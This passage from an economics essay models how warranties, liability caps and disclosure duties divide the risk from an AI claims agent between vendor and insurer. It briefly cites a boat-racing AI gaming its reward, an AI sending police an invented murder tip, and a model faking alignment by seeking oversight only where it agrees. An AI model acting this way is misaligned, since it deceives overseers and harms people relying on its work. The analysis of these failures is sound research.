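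A forecaster with no fee at stake would be easier to motivate, since even $8,100 is a reason to be honest if lying brings no benefit. But an outsider would usually know less about the model than the vendor. And if the vendor knows no more than the insurer, an honest vendor will report 0.10, which the insurer already believed. The rule could still help by giving the vendor some reason to find out more.

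### Contracts and reward functions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the same theory to the relationship between an AI system and its designers. It compares a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores a system's actions during training. Designers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons that lawyers leave gaps in contracts. A goal that current methods can't teach a system is like a fact that no party can prove in court. OpenAI once rewarded a system with points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race.

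Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the most useful lesson comes from how people deal with gaps in contracts. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and someone later puts a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing that a boss, a court or other people would object to a broken vase. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid it. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police fits this pattern, since a human temp given the same instructions would probably have known not to invent information about a murder.

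A contract between firms poses a different problem from designing an AI. A designer chooses the AI's goal, so in principle their goals should match, and the trouble starts when the reward function misstates what the designer wanted. The vendor and the insurer know from the start that their profits are separate. The AI is the product in their contract, not a party to it, so fines and scoring rules can affect the model only through the work they lead the vendor to do. An honest vendor could still train a model on a flawed reward function, and a vendor with a well-behaved model may have a contract that gives it no reason to keep the model that way after the next update.

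One of their more speculative ideas resembles a reporting rule. A system's willingness to ask for human input might be a signal of its alignment, because human correction reduces a badly aligned system's reward, by its own measure, more than a well-aligned system's. But they note that if requests were simply counted, a system could ask for input only where it already agrees with people and act unsupervised elsewhere. That would make the signal too easy to fake, like a vendor's low forecast.

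The idea of implied terms applies more directly to companies. Courts read unwritten duties into commercial contracts, and an insurer might hope that one covers careless safety work. Vendors supply their services "as is" largely to exclude such duties. Even if that wording failed, a court that found an implied duty of reasonable care would still have to determine how much care the vendor had taken.

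## Warranties and the division of loss

A court can't easily judge how much care a vendor took, but it can usually establish that an insurer using the vendor's model refused several thousand valid claims. Under an outcome warranty, the vendor promises to pay if the model causes a defined loss, however careful the vendor was. This gives the vendor a reason to prevent failures even though nobody can observe its work. But the insurer also has safety work to do, and it has less reason to do that work the more of the loss the vendor covers.

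### The best split in the claims example

Suppose the vendor must pay a share s of the $10m loss from a serious failure, and the insurer bears the rest. With no warranty s is 0, and with a full warranty it is 1. The vendor chooses v to minimise its expected payment plus the cost of its work:

10s(p0 − v − b) + 100v²

A little more risk reduction saves the vendor 10s per unit and costs it 200v, so it stops at v = 10s/200. The insurer minimises 10(1 − s)(p0 − v − b) + 300b² and stops at b = 10(1 − s)/600. Substituting both into the total cost (expected loss plus all safety work, with p0 at its average of 0.10) gives, in millions of dollars,

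0.729 + (s − 0.75)²/3

so the best share for the vendor is 0.75.

| Vendor's share of the loss | Vendor's risk reduction (v) | Insurer's risk reduction (b) | Yearly chance of failure | Expected loss | Safety costs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient benchmark | 0.050 | 0.017 | 3.3% | $0.333m | $0.333m | $0.667m |
| 0 (no warranty) | 0 | 0.017 | 8.3% | $0.833m | $0.083m | $0.917m |
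| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 6.7% | $0.667m | $0.083m | $0.750m |
| 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 5.8% | $0.583m | $0.146m | $0.729m |
| 1 (full warranty) | 0.050 | 0 | 5.0% | $0.500m | $0.250m | $0.750m |

The vendor bears a large share of the loss because its work is cheaper than the insurer's. If the vendor's work costs Av² and the insurer's costs Bb², the best share to assign the vendor is B/(A + B), which here is 300/400, or 0.75. The exact figure matters little, since a share of 0.6 would cost only $7,500 a year more, whereas having no warranty would cost $187,500 more.

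The warranty also changes the price. At a share of 0.75, the vendor expects to pay out about $0.44m a year and spend $0.14m on safety. The total of about $0.58m exceeds the usual fee of $0.5m, so the vendor would refuse these terms at that fee. But the warranted agent is worth about $1.05m a year to the insurer before the fee, so both companies gain at any fee between $0.58m and $1.05m. Without the warranty, an insurer that realises the vendor will do no safety work should pay at most $0.28m.

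### Assumptions about risk and effort

Neither formula for effort contains p0. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves $0.1m in expected loss whether the model is the safer or the riskier kind, and the warranty divides that saving in the same way. Two companies that know nothing about p0, or disagree about it, will therefore choose the same effort as they would if they knew it. This is a considerable advantage over reporting rules, which need an informed party. The companies' beliefs about p0 affect only the fee they will accept.

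The result assumes that the two efforts are additive, so that each removes a fixed amount of risk regardless of the starting level or what the other company does. In practice, safety work often removes a proportion of failures. If human reviewers caught a fifth of them, they would cut the yearly risk by 1.4 percentage points for the safer kind of model and by 4.4 for the riskier kind. The insurer's effort would then depend on what it believed about p0, and each company's work would change the value of the other's.

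The formulas also treat both companies as risk-neutral, so that a 5.8% chance of owing $7.5m is no worse than a certain bill for $0.44m. That may be roughly true of a very large technology company. A start-up with $5m in the bank would want a smaller share, and couldn't pay a larger one anyway. (A liability cap has a similar effect, because it lowers the share the vendor really bears.)

Finally, the formulas assume that the agent is deployed. Suppose the insurer has just paid the year's fee when it learns that p0 is 0.22. At a share of 0.75, using the agent for the year is still worth about $0.75m to the insurer, because the vendor would pay for most of any failure, but it would cost the vendor about $1.48m. Withdrawing the agent would leave the two companies $0.73m better off together, but the warranty gives the insurer no reason to do so.

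### Holmström's result

Even the best split costs $62,500 a year more than the benchmark, and a more elaborate warranty could not recover the difference. Moral hazard is the temptation to do less when one's effort is hidden and someone else bears part of the cost. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) shows that when members of a group share what they produce and cannot see one another's effort, no way of dividing the proceeds gives all of them full incentives.

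The proof is short for the claims example. Suppose a court can establish only whether a serious failure happened. The vendor and the insurer must each stand to lose $10m from a failure if they are to do their efficient shares of the work, so their losses would have to total $20m. But under any contract, a payment from one company to the other leaves their combined loss at $10m.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes that fills gaps in Holmstrom's proof, covers teams of any size and any sharing rule, including rules with sudden jumps. At the efficient level of effort, a member who slacks slightly saves effort worth about as much as the output the team loses. Nobody knows who slacked, so to deter slacking the rule has to cut each member's pay by at least that much. In a team of five, total pay must fall by at least five times the lost output, but a rule that only divides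 the output can cut total pay by no more than the loss.

One remedy is to pay some of the money to someone outside the team. Holmstrom argues that an owner who does none of the work can usefully run such a scheme. In the claims example, the insurer could bear its own $10m loss while the vendor paid another $10m to an outsider. Both would then do their efficient share. The outsider would expect to receive about $0.33m a year and could pay the companies that much in advance, so the arrangement would cost them nothing on average.

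After a failure, however, the companies can save $10m by not telling the outsider. If they split this saving equally, the vendor pays the insurer $5m to keep quiet, and each company ends up losing $5m from the failure. If both foresee this, they will work only as hard as they would under an even split of the loss. The total cost rises to $0.75m, which is worse than under an ordinary warranty with a share of 0.75, and the companies also have a reason to conceal the failure from everyone else. Fines paid to an outsider had the same weakness in the reporting game.

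The outsider would also have a motive to cause failures. If the vendor cut v from 0.05 to 0.04, it would save $90,000 of work and expect to pay $100,000 more in penalties, a net cost of $10,000. The outsider would expect to gain $100,000, so it could bribe the vendor $50,000 to do less testing, and both would profit at the insurer's expense.

The remedy also assumes that the parties are risk-neutral. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) argues that payments to outsiders do not generally produce efficient effort from risk-averse team members. Among contracts that keep the money within the team, the "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one after a bad result, works in the widest range of cases. Under such a contract, two companies would presumably have to draw lots to decide which one pays the other a very large sum, and neither board seems likely to agree.

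### Warranties on ordinary goods

Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, used the same problem to explain warranties on manufactured products. How long a car engine lasts, for example, depends on how well the manufacturer built it and how carefully the owner drives. In their model, the buyer and seller agree on a price and a warranty, and then each chooses how much effort to make without the other seeing it. Wehrt (1998) explains in the encyclopedia article *Warranties* that the seller would make full effort only under a full warranty and the buyer only without one, so the best warranty normally covers part of the loss.

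How far a partial warranty falls short depends on how the two sides' efforts interact. If the efforts are complements, more of one makes the other more productive, as when a vendor's clear logs help the insurer's reviewers find mistakes, and both sides do too little. If they are substitutes, for instance because the reviewers mostly catch faults that better testing would have removed, the effect on each side's effort is ambiguous.

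Most warranties also expire well before the product wears out. Ross and Cooper (1986), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, explain this as a balance between the seller's quality and the buyer's care, and find that under certain conditions a two-period warranty can achieve the full-information result. Because the manufacturer builds in quality at the start but the owner has to take care of the product for years, generous early cover can motivate the manufacturer, and ending it later leaves the owner with a reason to maintain the product.

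This reasoning fits a boiler better than an AI agent, because an AI vendor does part of its safety work after delivery, when it monitors the agent and tests updates. A warranty that ended after three months would give the vendor no reason to test an update in the seventh month. The companies could restart the warranty with each update, but if updates were monthly, the cover would never lapse and the insurer's incentive would weaken.

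There is a little experimental evidence on how buyers respond to warranties. *Double Moral Hazard*, a paper by Coricelli and Luini hosted by the University of Trento, reports an experiment in which students in Siena bid in groups of three for a product whose quality they could not see. A good product could last ten periods with good maintenance and eight without, while a poor one could last seven with it and five without. The winning bidder learned the quality and then decided each period whether to pay for maintenance. The warranty lasted zero, two, three or five periods, depending on the session, and refunded the price if the product broke during the warranty.

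| Product | High effort with a warranty | High effort without a warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 84% | 80% |
| Poor | 63% | 83% |

The warranty seems to have made buyers careless only with poor products. But its estimated effect on effort was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), and the regression fitted a single effect for good and poor products together, so it didn't test whether the effect differed between them. Coricelli and Luini also conclude that short warranties were efficient and full ones were not, but they measured efficiency by how often the product changed hands, not by total cost. The original seller was a computer, so the experiment can't show whether warranties improve quality. Unlike these buyers, the claims insurer wouldn't know whether it had a poor product.

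### Constant shares when losses vary

The claims example has only one size of loss. In practice losses vary, and the contract could set a different share for each amount. Suppose the insurer bears any loss below $5m and the vendor bears all of any larger loss. An insurer facing a loss of $4.9m would then gain by letting it grow past $5m.

Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, give a more general argument for a constant share. They assume that whoever evaluates the contract doesn't know everything the parties could do, and so judges it by the expected payoff it guarantees each of them. If one party receives a quarter of the proceeds and can secure $1,000 for itself, the total must be at least $4,000, so the other party gets at least $3,000 whatever the first party does. They prove that no other form of contract provides a better guarantee.

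The proof requires risk-neutral parties and no limit on what either can owe, but most AI contracts include such a limit. It also requires enough uncertainty about both sides. If the contract's designer can predict how the party that moves first will choose among several levels of input, a more complicated contract may do better than a constant share. The contracts in the model divide everything the parties produce, whereas a warranty divides only the losses. The argument therefore gives some support to a constant share in AI warranties but doesn't determine what the share should be.

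### Models of AI accuracy and human checking

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a professional, such as a doctor, who asks an AI whether a risky action is safe. With some probability the AI is reliable and gives the right answer. Otherwise it is hallucinating, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. The user can spend resources to check the answer, which sometimes exposes a hallucination. The developer can invest in accuracy, but the user can't see this investment. The harm falls on a client, but the results are the same if the user suffers part of it.

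If the user is liable for the whole loss, it checks and acts efficiently, but the developer invests nothing in extra accuracy, because the user won't pay for accuracy it can't see and the developer has no other reason to provide it. If the developer is liable instead, it invests, but a user who cares little about its reputation follows every favourable answer without checking. The same two failures occur in the claims example at shares of 0 and 1.

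De Chiara and colleagues find that whether user or developer liability is better depends on how accurate the AI already is. User liability can be better only if checking is worth its cost and the AI's baseline accuracy is in a middle range. Above that range, users stop checking anyway, and developer liability is better because it still encourages investment. In their illustrative example, developer liability becomes better once the AI is reliable about 65% of the time before any new investment. An AI that reliable is correct about 83% of the time, because its random answers are sometimes right.

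In their model, unlike in the claims example, the developer's and user's efforts interact, so a user who gets better at spotting errors can make the AI less accurate. A liable developer expects fewer hallucinations to cause harm when the user checks, so it may invest less in accuracy than it should. An insurer that hires excellent reviewers might therefore end up with a less accurate agent.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that users who judge the AI's accuracy correctly should bear the whole loss. The conclusions differ because their buyers know the accuracy before they buy, so the manufacturer can charge more for a better product. De Chiara and colleagues get the same result when they assume accuracy is public. An insurer buying a claims agent can't see the agent's rate of rare serious failures,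 so for that risk the version with hidden accuracy is much closer to the insurer's position.

Obidzinski and Oytana mainly study users who trust an AI too much. A user who believes that a 99% accurate system is 99.5% accurate thinks errors are half as common as they are, and so puts too little effort into their own judgment. Making the manufacturer bear part of the loss can help, but it gives the user even less reason to make that effort. It can also raise or lower the manufacturer's investment, depending on how quickly the user's impression of accuracy rises with actual accuracy. The evidence on over-trust is mixed. One study they cite found that managers relied too heavily on AI advice, while another found that radiologists used it too little.

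Over-trust also reduces demand for warranties. Wehrt explains that buyers who underestimate the failure rate will refuse to pay the true cost of cover. If the claims insurer believes the yearly risk of failure is 1% when it is really 5.8%, a promise to pay $7.5m after a failure is worth $75,000 a year to it, but the vendor needs about $440,000 a year to provide that promise.

### Failures with a traceable cause

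Holmström's limit applies when a court knows that a failure happened but not whose neglect led to it. If the records could separate the failures that the vendor should have prevented from those that the insurer should have prevented, the vendor could pay the full $10m for the first kind and nothing for the second. Each company would then face the whole cost of its own neglect, and the total cost would fall to the benchmark of $0.667m.

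*Quality Implications of Warranties in a Supply Chain* considers a buyer and a supplier who each make components of one product. A warranty based on failures in use gives both full incentives for quality if the supplier doesn't pay for the buyer's defects. A penalty based on inspecting the supplier's parts on arrival also works, even if the inspection misses some defects. The penalty depends only on the supplier's work, so it can motivate the supplier without protecting the buyer from its own mistakes.

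But some failures have no single cause. Suppose the agent misreads a storm-surge clause, and the insurer has switched off human review to clear a backlog. Either company could have prevented the wrongful refusals, so asking which one caused them has no useful answer. Wehrt makes the same point about car engines, arguing that many risks are best controlled by the seller's care and the buyer's together, and that such a problem can't be broken into separate parts.

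*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) examines how the available records limit what liability can achieve when an AI acts as a doctor. These records include the AI's inputs, warnings, prescriptions and follow-up instructions. If they distinguish the AI's errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and from the natural course of the disease, strong liability for the AI's faults works as it is meant to in accident law. If they don't, the payment meant to deter the AI's errors also insures patients against the results of their own carelessness. Where several causes combine, Chan argues that liability should be based on a score of marginal responsibility rather than a label for the most likely cause. Depending on the records, the best rule may be no liability, strict liability, negligence, a safe harbour, comparative fault or a continuous warranty.

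The developer also helps decide what the records contain. Chan calls this "algorithmic defensive design". For example, an AI claims agent could attach a note to every refusal advising the insurer to check the policy wording. The note would not help reviewers, who would soon stop reading it, but after a failure the records would show thousands of warnings that the insurer had ignored. A contract that divides losses by cause should therefore specify what the agent logs and prevent the vendor from changing the logging without the buyer's agreement.

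### Outcome and process warranties

Under a process warranty, a vendor promises to do specified training, testing or monitoring rather than to achieve a result. It is in breach if it doesn't do that work, whether or not the model ever fails. This kind of promise requires quite different evidence from a promise of results.

| | Outcome warranty | Process warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The vendor pays 75% of the loss if the agent wrongly refuses more than 1,000 claims in a month | The vendor runs 3,000 agreed test claims before every update |
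| What the insurer must prove | How many refusals were wrong, that the agent made them, and what they cost | That the vendor skipped the tests and, to recover its loss, that this caused the failure |
| Where most of the evidence is | In the insurer's own claims files | At the vendor's offices |
| Main weakness | The vendor also pays for failures the insurer could have prevented | The vendor owes nothing if it ran the agreed tests and they were the wrong ones |

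(If the vendor limits either promise to what it knew, the insurer has to prove the vendor's knowledge as well.)

Proving that a broken process promise caused a loss is especially hard. Civil courts generally ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose the insurer does its efficient share and the vendor has promised to do the same. With p0 at its average, the yearly chance of failure is 3.3% if the vendor keeps its promise and 8.3% if it does nothing. If it does nothing, about 60% of failures are due to the breach, so the insurer should win. If it does half the promised work, the chance of failure is 5.8% and only 43% of failures are due to the breach, so the insurer should lose. The vendor can avoid liability for the loss by doing just over a third of the promised work.

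It can also attribute failures to a riskier model. With p0 at 0.22, even complete neglect accounts for only about a quarter of failures. The contract could avoid the question of cause by setting a fixed payment for each missed test, although courts may not enforce a sum that is far out of proportion to the likely harm.

Obidzinski and Oytana list related problems with a negligence rule, under which a manufacturer is liable only if its AI falls below a required standard of accuracy. The right standard is hard to work out, manufacturers may misjudge how courts will interpret it, and establishing how much a manufacturer invested is expensive. A contract can be more precise than a general legal standard because it can name the tests, but the vendor and buyer have to choose those tests without knowing which failures to expect.

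A process promise avoids Holmström's limit, though, if compliance can be proved. If a court could verify the vendor's work, the contract could require v to be 0.05 and leave the whole loss with the insurer, which would then do its own efficient share. Alternatively, the vendor could give a full outcome warranty that the insurer keeps only if it carries out specified checks. Either arrangement brings the total cost down to $0.667m.

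The reverse arrangement probably suits AI agents better. Human reviews and payment limits leave records in the insurer's systems, while much of a vendor's safety work is research that nobody could reduce to a checklist in advance. Ordinary warranties often work this way. Wehrt notes that many exclude products whose owners neglected regular maintenance.

De Chiara and colleagues examine a version of this rule that makes the user liable unless it checked the AI's answer. They find that users check too much because they do so partly to shift the liability. And once the AI is accurate enough that users stop checking, the developer owes nothing and stops investing. The insurer would also have to prove that its reviews took place. A log can record that a reviewer had each file open for four minutes, but not whether the reviewer read it.

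### Warranties as signals of quality

Buyers often take a long warranty as a sign of a good product. The standard economic explanation for why this can be reasonable is that a warranty costs less to provide if the product rarely fails, so a seller of reliable products can afford a promise that other sellers can't. In another of Coricelli and Luini's experiments, student sellers knew the quality of their products and offered a warranty with all 18 of the good ones but only 3 of the 9 poor ones.

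A warranty can signal a safer model only if the vendor knows which kind it has. In the claims example, a warranty with a share of 0.75 costs the vendor about $0.35m a year in expected payments and safety work if its model is the safer kind, and about $1.48m if it is the riskier kind. At a fee of $0.8m, a vendor that knew it had the riskier kind would refuse to give the warranty. But a vendor that doesn't know expects a cost of $0.58m whichever kind it has, and will sign. The insurer should therefore still put the chance of the riskier kind at 20% after such a vendor signs.

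Wehrt makes a similar point about design flaws, which affect every unit of a product. A supplier unaware of such a flaw would offer a warranty by mistake. Wehrt suggests that this is why the literature concentrates on manufacturing faults, which affect only some units. A fault in an AI model is closer to a design flaw, because every customer runs the same model.

Even an informed seller's warranty may not clearly signal quality when the buyer's care also matters. Coricelli and Luini report that Lutz, in *Warranties as Signals Under Consumer Moral Hazard*, found an equilibrium in which a limited warranty and a low price indicate high quality. A high price is not a reliable signal either. De Chiara and colleagues note that price signals generally require better products to cost more per unit to produce, and in their model greater accuracy is a one-off investment. The insurer can still infer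 from a warranty that the vendor, if able to pay claims, now has a reason to do safety work.

### Dividing risk by control

Lawyers who draft AI contracts have come to divide losses according to who controls each risk. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, covers vendors that use AI to produce work for a customer, such as software or a financial model. It reports that broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products, but are under growing pressure where AI performs important business functions. More sophisticated customers now ask for accuracy standards, testing duties and agreed points for human oversight.

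Under the firm's proposal, the vendor is responsible for meeting the specification, using approved AI tools and testing the result. The customer is responsible for the data and instructions it supplies, any changes it makes, uses outside the agreed purpose, and decisions it makes without a review it agreed to carry out. The vendor is liable if AI-written code contains a security flaw on delivery, but the customer bears the risk if it alters the code without retesting it or runs it in an untested environment.

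The proposal combines promises about process with a division of loss by cause, so it works best when the records show what went wrong. For the claims agent, it would handle a corrupted policy database or an update the vendor never tested fairly well. It gives less guidance if the vendor ran every agreed test, the insurer completed every agreed review, and the agent still misread the storm-surge clause. A specification requiring the agent to apply every clause correctly might settle who bears the loss, but vendors try to avoid guaranteeing particular outcomes.

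The remedies also limit how much of the loss the vendor bears. Morgan Lewis suggests that ordinary defects stay under the contract's general liability cap, with correction or repeat performance as the first remedy. That makes sense for a faulty report, which the vendor can rewrite before anyone relies on it. Correcting a claims agent would stop it from refusing valid claims, but the insurer would still bear most of the $10m loss from the earlier refusals.

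## Who has reason to look for the risk

A vendor and an insurer may both put p0 at 0.10 partly because neither has paid to find out more. No affordable test would reveal the exact risk, but a good one could change their estimate of the odds that they have the riskier kind of model. The contract largely determines who gains from the result, and therefore whether anyone runs the test.

### What a test is worth

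Suppose the vendor's warranty covers 75% of the loss, and both companies do the safety work it gives them reason to do. The safer kind of model has a 2.8% yearly chance of serious failure, and using it leaves the companies together $0.771m a year better off, after expected losses and safety costs. The riskier kind has a 17.8% chance, and using it leaves them $0.729m a year worse off. If they can't tell which kind they have, they should still use the agent, because the average gain is $0.471m a year.

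A perfect test, run before any safety work, would let them drop the riskier kind. They have that kind 20% of the time, so the test is worth 0.2 × $0.729m, or about $0.146m.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one fails 60% of riskier models but also 5% of safer ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which fails the test is the riskier kind is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

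Using such a model would lose the companies about $0.354m on average (0.75 × $0.729m − 0.25 × $0.771m), so they should drop it. The test fails 16% of models, so it is worth about $0.057m (0.16 × $0.354m). A pass lowers the chance that the model is the riskier kind from 20% to 9.5%, but this adds nothing to the test's value because the companies would have used the agent anyway.

The companies should use any model with less than a 51% chance of being the riskier kind. If the test wrongly failed 20% of safer models, a failed result would raise that chance to only 43%. The companies would still use the model, so the test would be worthless to them.

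These values are for one customer and one year. If twenty similar insurers use the same model, a single test could serve them all, and even the imperfect test would be worth about $1.1m a year.

### What the vendor does with bad news

Suppose the vendor tests the model privately and learns that it is the riskier kind, while the insurer still assumes 0.10. Under the 75% warranty, the vendor expects to pay 0.178 × $7.5m, or about $1.34m a year. That is more than the agent is worth to the insurer, so no fee the insurer would accept could cover it, and the vendor withdraws.

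With a $0.5m liability cap instead, the vendor does almost no safety work. The riskier model has about a 20% chance of failing, so the vendor expects to pay about $0.10m. It keeps roughly $0.4m of the usual $0.5m fee and still sells. (The insurer would pay that fee only if it overestimated the vendor's safety work.)

The vendor can predict all this before it decides whether to test. With the warranty and a fee of $0.8m, a perfect test saves the vendor about $0.136m a year on average, close to what the test is worth to both companies together. With the cap and the usual fee, the vendor would sell whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to it.

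The insurer, unlike the vendor, has more reason to look for the risk under the cap than under the warranty. Under the cap, it would lose more than $0.8m a year on a riskier model, even if the vendor did its efficient share of safety work. Under the warranty with a fee of $0.8m, it would lose only about $0.05m. The warranty therefore shifts most of the reason to test from the insurer to the vendor, which is better placed to do the testing.

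### Duties to disclose the result

If an insurer demands to see all of a vendor's test results so that bad ones can't be hidden, the vendor can comply by not testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can each pay to learn how much harm their product will cause. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, because some silent firms don't know their product's risk. If disclosure is mandatory, firms can't withhold bad results, so testing is worth less to them and fewer firms test.

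Mandatory disclosure makes better use of whatever firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads them to find out more, so either rule can be better for society. The difference disappears if firms are liable for all the harm they cause, since customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk.

The claims example gives similar results. The table shows what a perfect test is worth to the vendor, before the cost of running it.

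| Terms | Vendor may keep a bad result quiet | Vendor must disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% warranty, fee fixed at $0.8m | $0.14m | $0.14m |
| $0.5m cap, fee fixed at $0.5m | $0 | −$0.08m |
| $0.5m cap, fee equal to what the insurer thinks the agent is worth | $0.23m | $0.18m |

In the last row, an insurer pays about $0.35m for an untested agent and $0.63m for one it knows is the safer kind, so the vendor can charge more after a good test result. (The $0.23m assumes that insurers take silence to mean there was no test.) Under these terms the test is worth $0.18m to the two companies together, so a duty to disclose the result gives the vendor exactly the right incentive to test, while freedom to stay silent gives it too much.

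Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, reaches the same conclusion for sellers, though buyers may investigate only if they are free to keep quiet about what they find. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, add that mandatory disclosure is ideal if seller and buyer start out equally ignorant, but not if the seller knows more than the buyer before it investigates.

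Polinsky and Shavell are less favourable to mandatory disclosure because the firms in their model charge every customer the same price and so capture only part of the value of good news. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm that must disclose gets half of what the information is worth to society. Vendors that sell at list prices are probably closer to the middle row of the table, where a vendor that must disclose is better off not testing.

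A duty to disclose before signing can deter a party from revealing what it learns afterwards, because it may be unable to prove when it learned it (Pavan and Tirole, 2023, *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*). A vendor that finds a fault in the fourth month of the contract might stay silent for fear that the insurer will claim the vendor knew all along. Dated test records would help the vendor show when it found the fault.

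Pavan and Tirole find that mandatory disclosure is always best for information a party acquires without trying, but is justified only under strong conditions for information a party went looking for. They trace a similar distinction to the legal scholar Anthony Kronman, who thought homeowners should have to disclose termites they noticed while living in the house, but not what they learned through deliberate investigation. An AI vendor receives complaints from other customers without looking for them, so a duty to pass them on should do little to discourage testing.

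Harsher penalties for hiding results may not help either. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that a seller discloses less often with higher damages for withholding an estimate or a higher chance of being caught. A plausible reason is that buyers will pay more for a product with an undisclosed risk if they would have a good claim for damages.

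### Shavell on liability and learning

The liability rule affects how much parties test, even when they have no duty to disclose. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asks when the law gives people enough reason to learn how dangerous their activities are. Under strict liability, a party pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. It therefore receives the whole benefit of learning about the risk, and chooses the right amount of investigation and care.

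Under negligence, a party's incentive to look for risk depends largely on how the standard of care treats ignorance. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) builds on Shavell's work to compare several versions of the standard. A "complete" negligence rule treats failing to become informed as negligence in itself. An "actual information" rule requires only the care appropriate to what the party actually knew, which can make knowledge a burden.

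Suppose a vendor owes the full $10m if it was negligent and nothing if it took care, where care means doing $0.25m of safety work and never selling a model it knows to be the riskier kind. Under the actual-information rule, a vendor that hasn't tested keeps $0.25m of its $0.5m fee. A vendor that runs a perfect test has to withdraw 20% of the time, so it expects to keep only $0.20m, before paying for the test.

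Under the complete rule, the untested vendor would be liable for every failure, at an expected cost of about $0.5m a year on top of its safety work. It would do better not to sell, so it would pay up to $0.20m for the test, more than the $0.13m the test is worth to both companies. This fits an argument by Kaplow and Shavell, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe, that negligence can encourage too much investigation because a party that meets the standard escapes all liability.

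Bajtelsmit and Thistle also show that insurance can make ignorance attractive to companies that dislike risk. A vendor giving the 75% warranty could insure its payments for about $0.44m a year if nobody knew which kind of model it had. After a test, the fair premium would be either $0.21m or $1.34m, depending on the result. The expected premium is the same, but a cautious vendor may avoid the test because it makes the premium uncertain. A different policy can remove this problem, for instance by charging everyone the same premium and giving a rebate to those who learn that they need to take more care and do so.

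### "To the vendor's knowledge"

Many commercial warranties contain a knowledge qualifier, which works much like the actual-information rule. A vendor might promise that "to the vendor's knowledge" the agent has no fault likely to cause a serious failure. If the vendor has never looked for such a fault, the promise is true even if the agent later makes thousands of wrongful refusals.

If that is the vendor's only promise, it keeps the whole $0.5m fee as long as it doesn't test. With a perfect test, it would lose the sale 20% of the time, an average loss of $0.1m, unless it was willing to lie. The qualifier also gives the vendor a reason to keep worrying results from the people whose knowledge counts. If the contract counts only what the directors know, an engineer's memo about a serious problem may not expose the vendor to liability until a director learns of it.

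AI vendors have reportedly begun to use such limits for copyright. *AI 代理人數據侵權風險轉嫁用戶 新創簽約須關注賠償條款* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report relaying a Startup Fortune article, says that many suppliers of AI agents will indemnify customers only for infringement the vendor committed knowingly. The report describes such knowledge as almost impossible for a customer to prove. It advises customers to strike the knowledge standard and suggests adding a warranty that the vendor holds the necessary rights, so that the customer can sue for breach without waiting for a copyright owner to sue first.

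The report quotes no contracts and gives no count of these clauses, so it is weak evidence of how common they are. The clauses also concern copyright, not the agent's behaviour. Standard terms mostly promise so little about behaviour that a qualifier would have nothing to limit.

A buyer with some bargaining power could ask for other wording.

| The vendor promises | What it owes if it never tested and the agent fails | What the insurer must prove |
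|---|---|---|
| No serious fault "to the vendor's knowledge" | Nothing | What the vendor knew |
| No serious fault that it "knew or should have known" about | Its share, if reasonable testing would have found the fault | What a reasonable vendor would have tested, and what it would have found |
| To run agreed tests and report the results | Whatever the contract sets for skipping them | That it skipped them |
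| To pay for a defined loss in any case (a flat warranty) | Its share | The failure and the size of the loss |

A "should have known" standard may be hard to use. Suppose the vendor did no safety work and skipped a test that catches 60% of riskier models, and the agent then failed. Because riskier models fail more often, the failure raises the chance that this was one of them to about 49%. The chance that the test would have flagged the model is only about 32%. If an insurer had to show that testing would more likely than not have prevented the loss, it would lose. It would lose even if the test were perfect, because the chance would then be about 49%, still just under half.

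A duty to test avoids this difficulty if the contract requires a vendor that skips the agreed tests to pay its share of any later loss, whether or not the tests would have caught the fault. That is close to the complete negligence rule. However, the vendor may run only the listed tests. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, which must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the brake cables last. A flat warranty needs no list and gives the vendor a reason to run tests that the insurer would never have thought of.

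### Lessons from company acquisitions

Lawyers have dealt with similar problems for decades in contracts for the sale of companies. The seller makes a long series of warranties about the company's assets, debts, contracts and staff, and the two sides' lawyers fight over nearly every one. Gilson (1984), in *Value Creation by Business Lawyers*, argues that much of this fighting is a mistake. The buyer's spending on investigation reduces the gains left for the two sides to divide, so both benefit if the side that can find a fact more cheaply does the work.

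This also applies to facts that neither side knows yet, so it is useful for AI. When one company acquires another, the buyer may want to know how well the two businesses would fit together. Gilson expects the buyer to find this out more cheaply, because it has already begun to study the seller, while the seller has had little reason to study the buyer. In other cases the cheapest investigator is an outsider, such as the seller's lawyer, who can often tell whether a sale would breach contracts the lawyer helped write. By the same reasoning, the AI vendor should probably test the model for general faults, and the insurer should test it on its own policies and claims. An evaluator that had already examined the underlying model might do some of this work for less than either.

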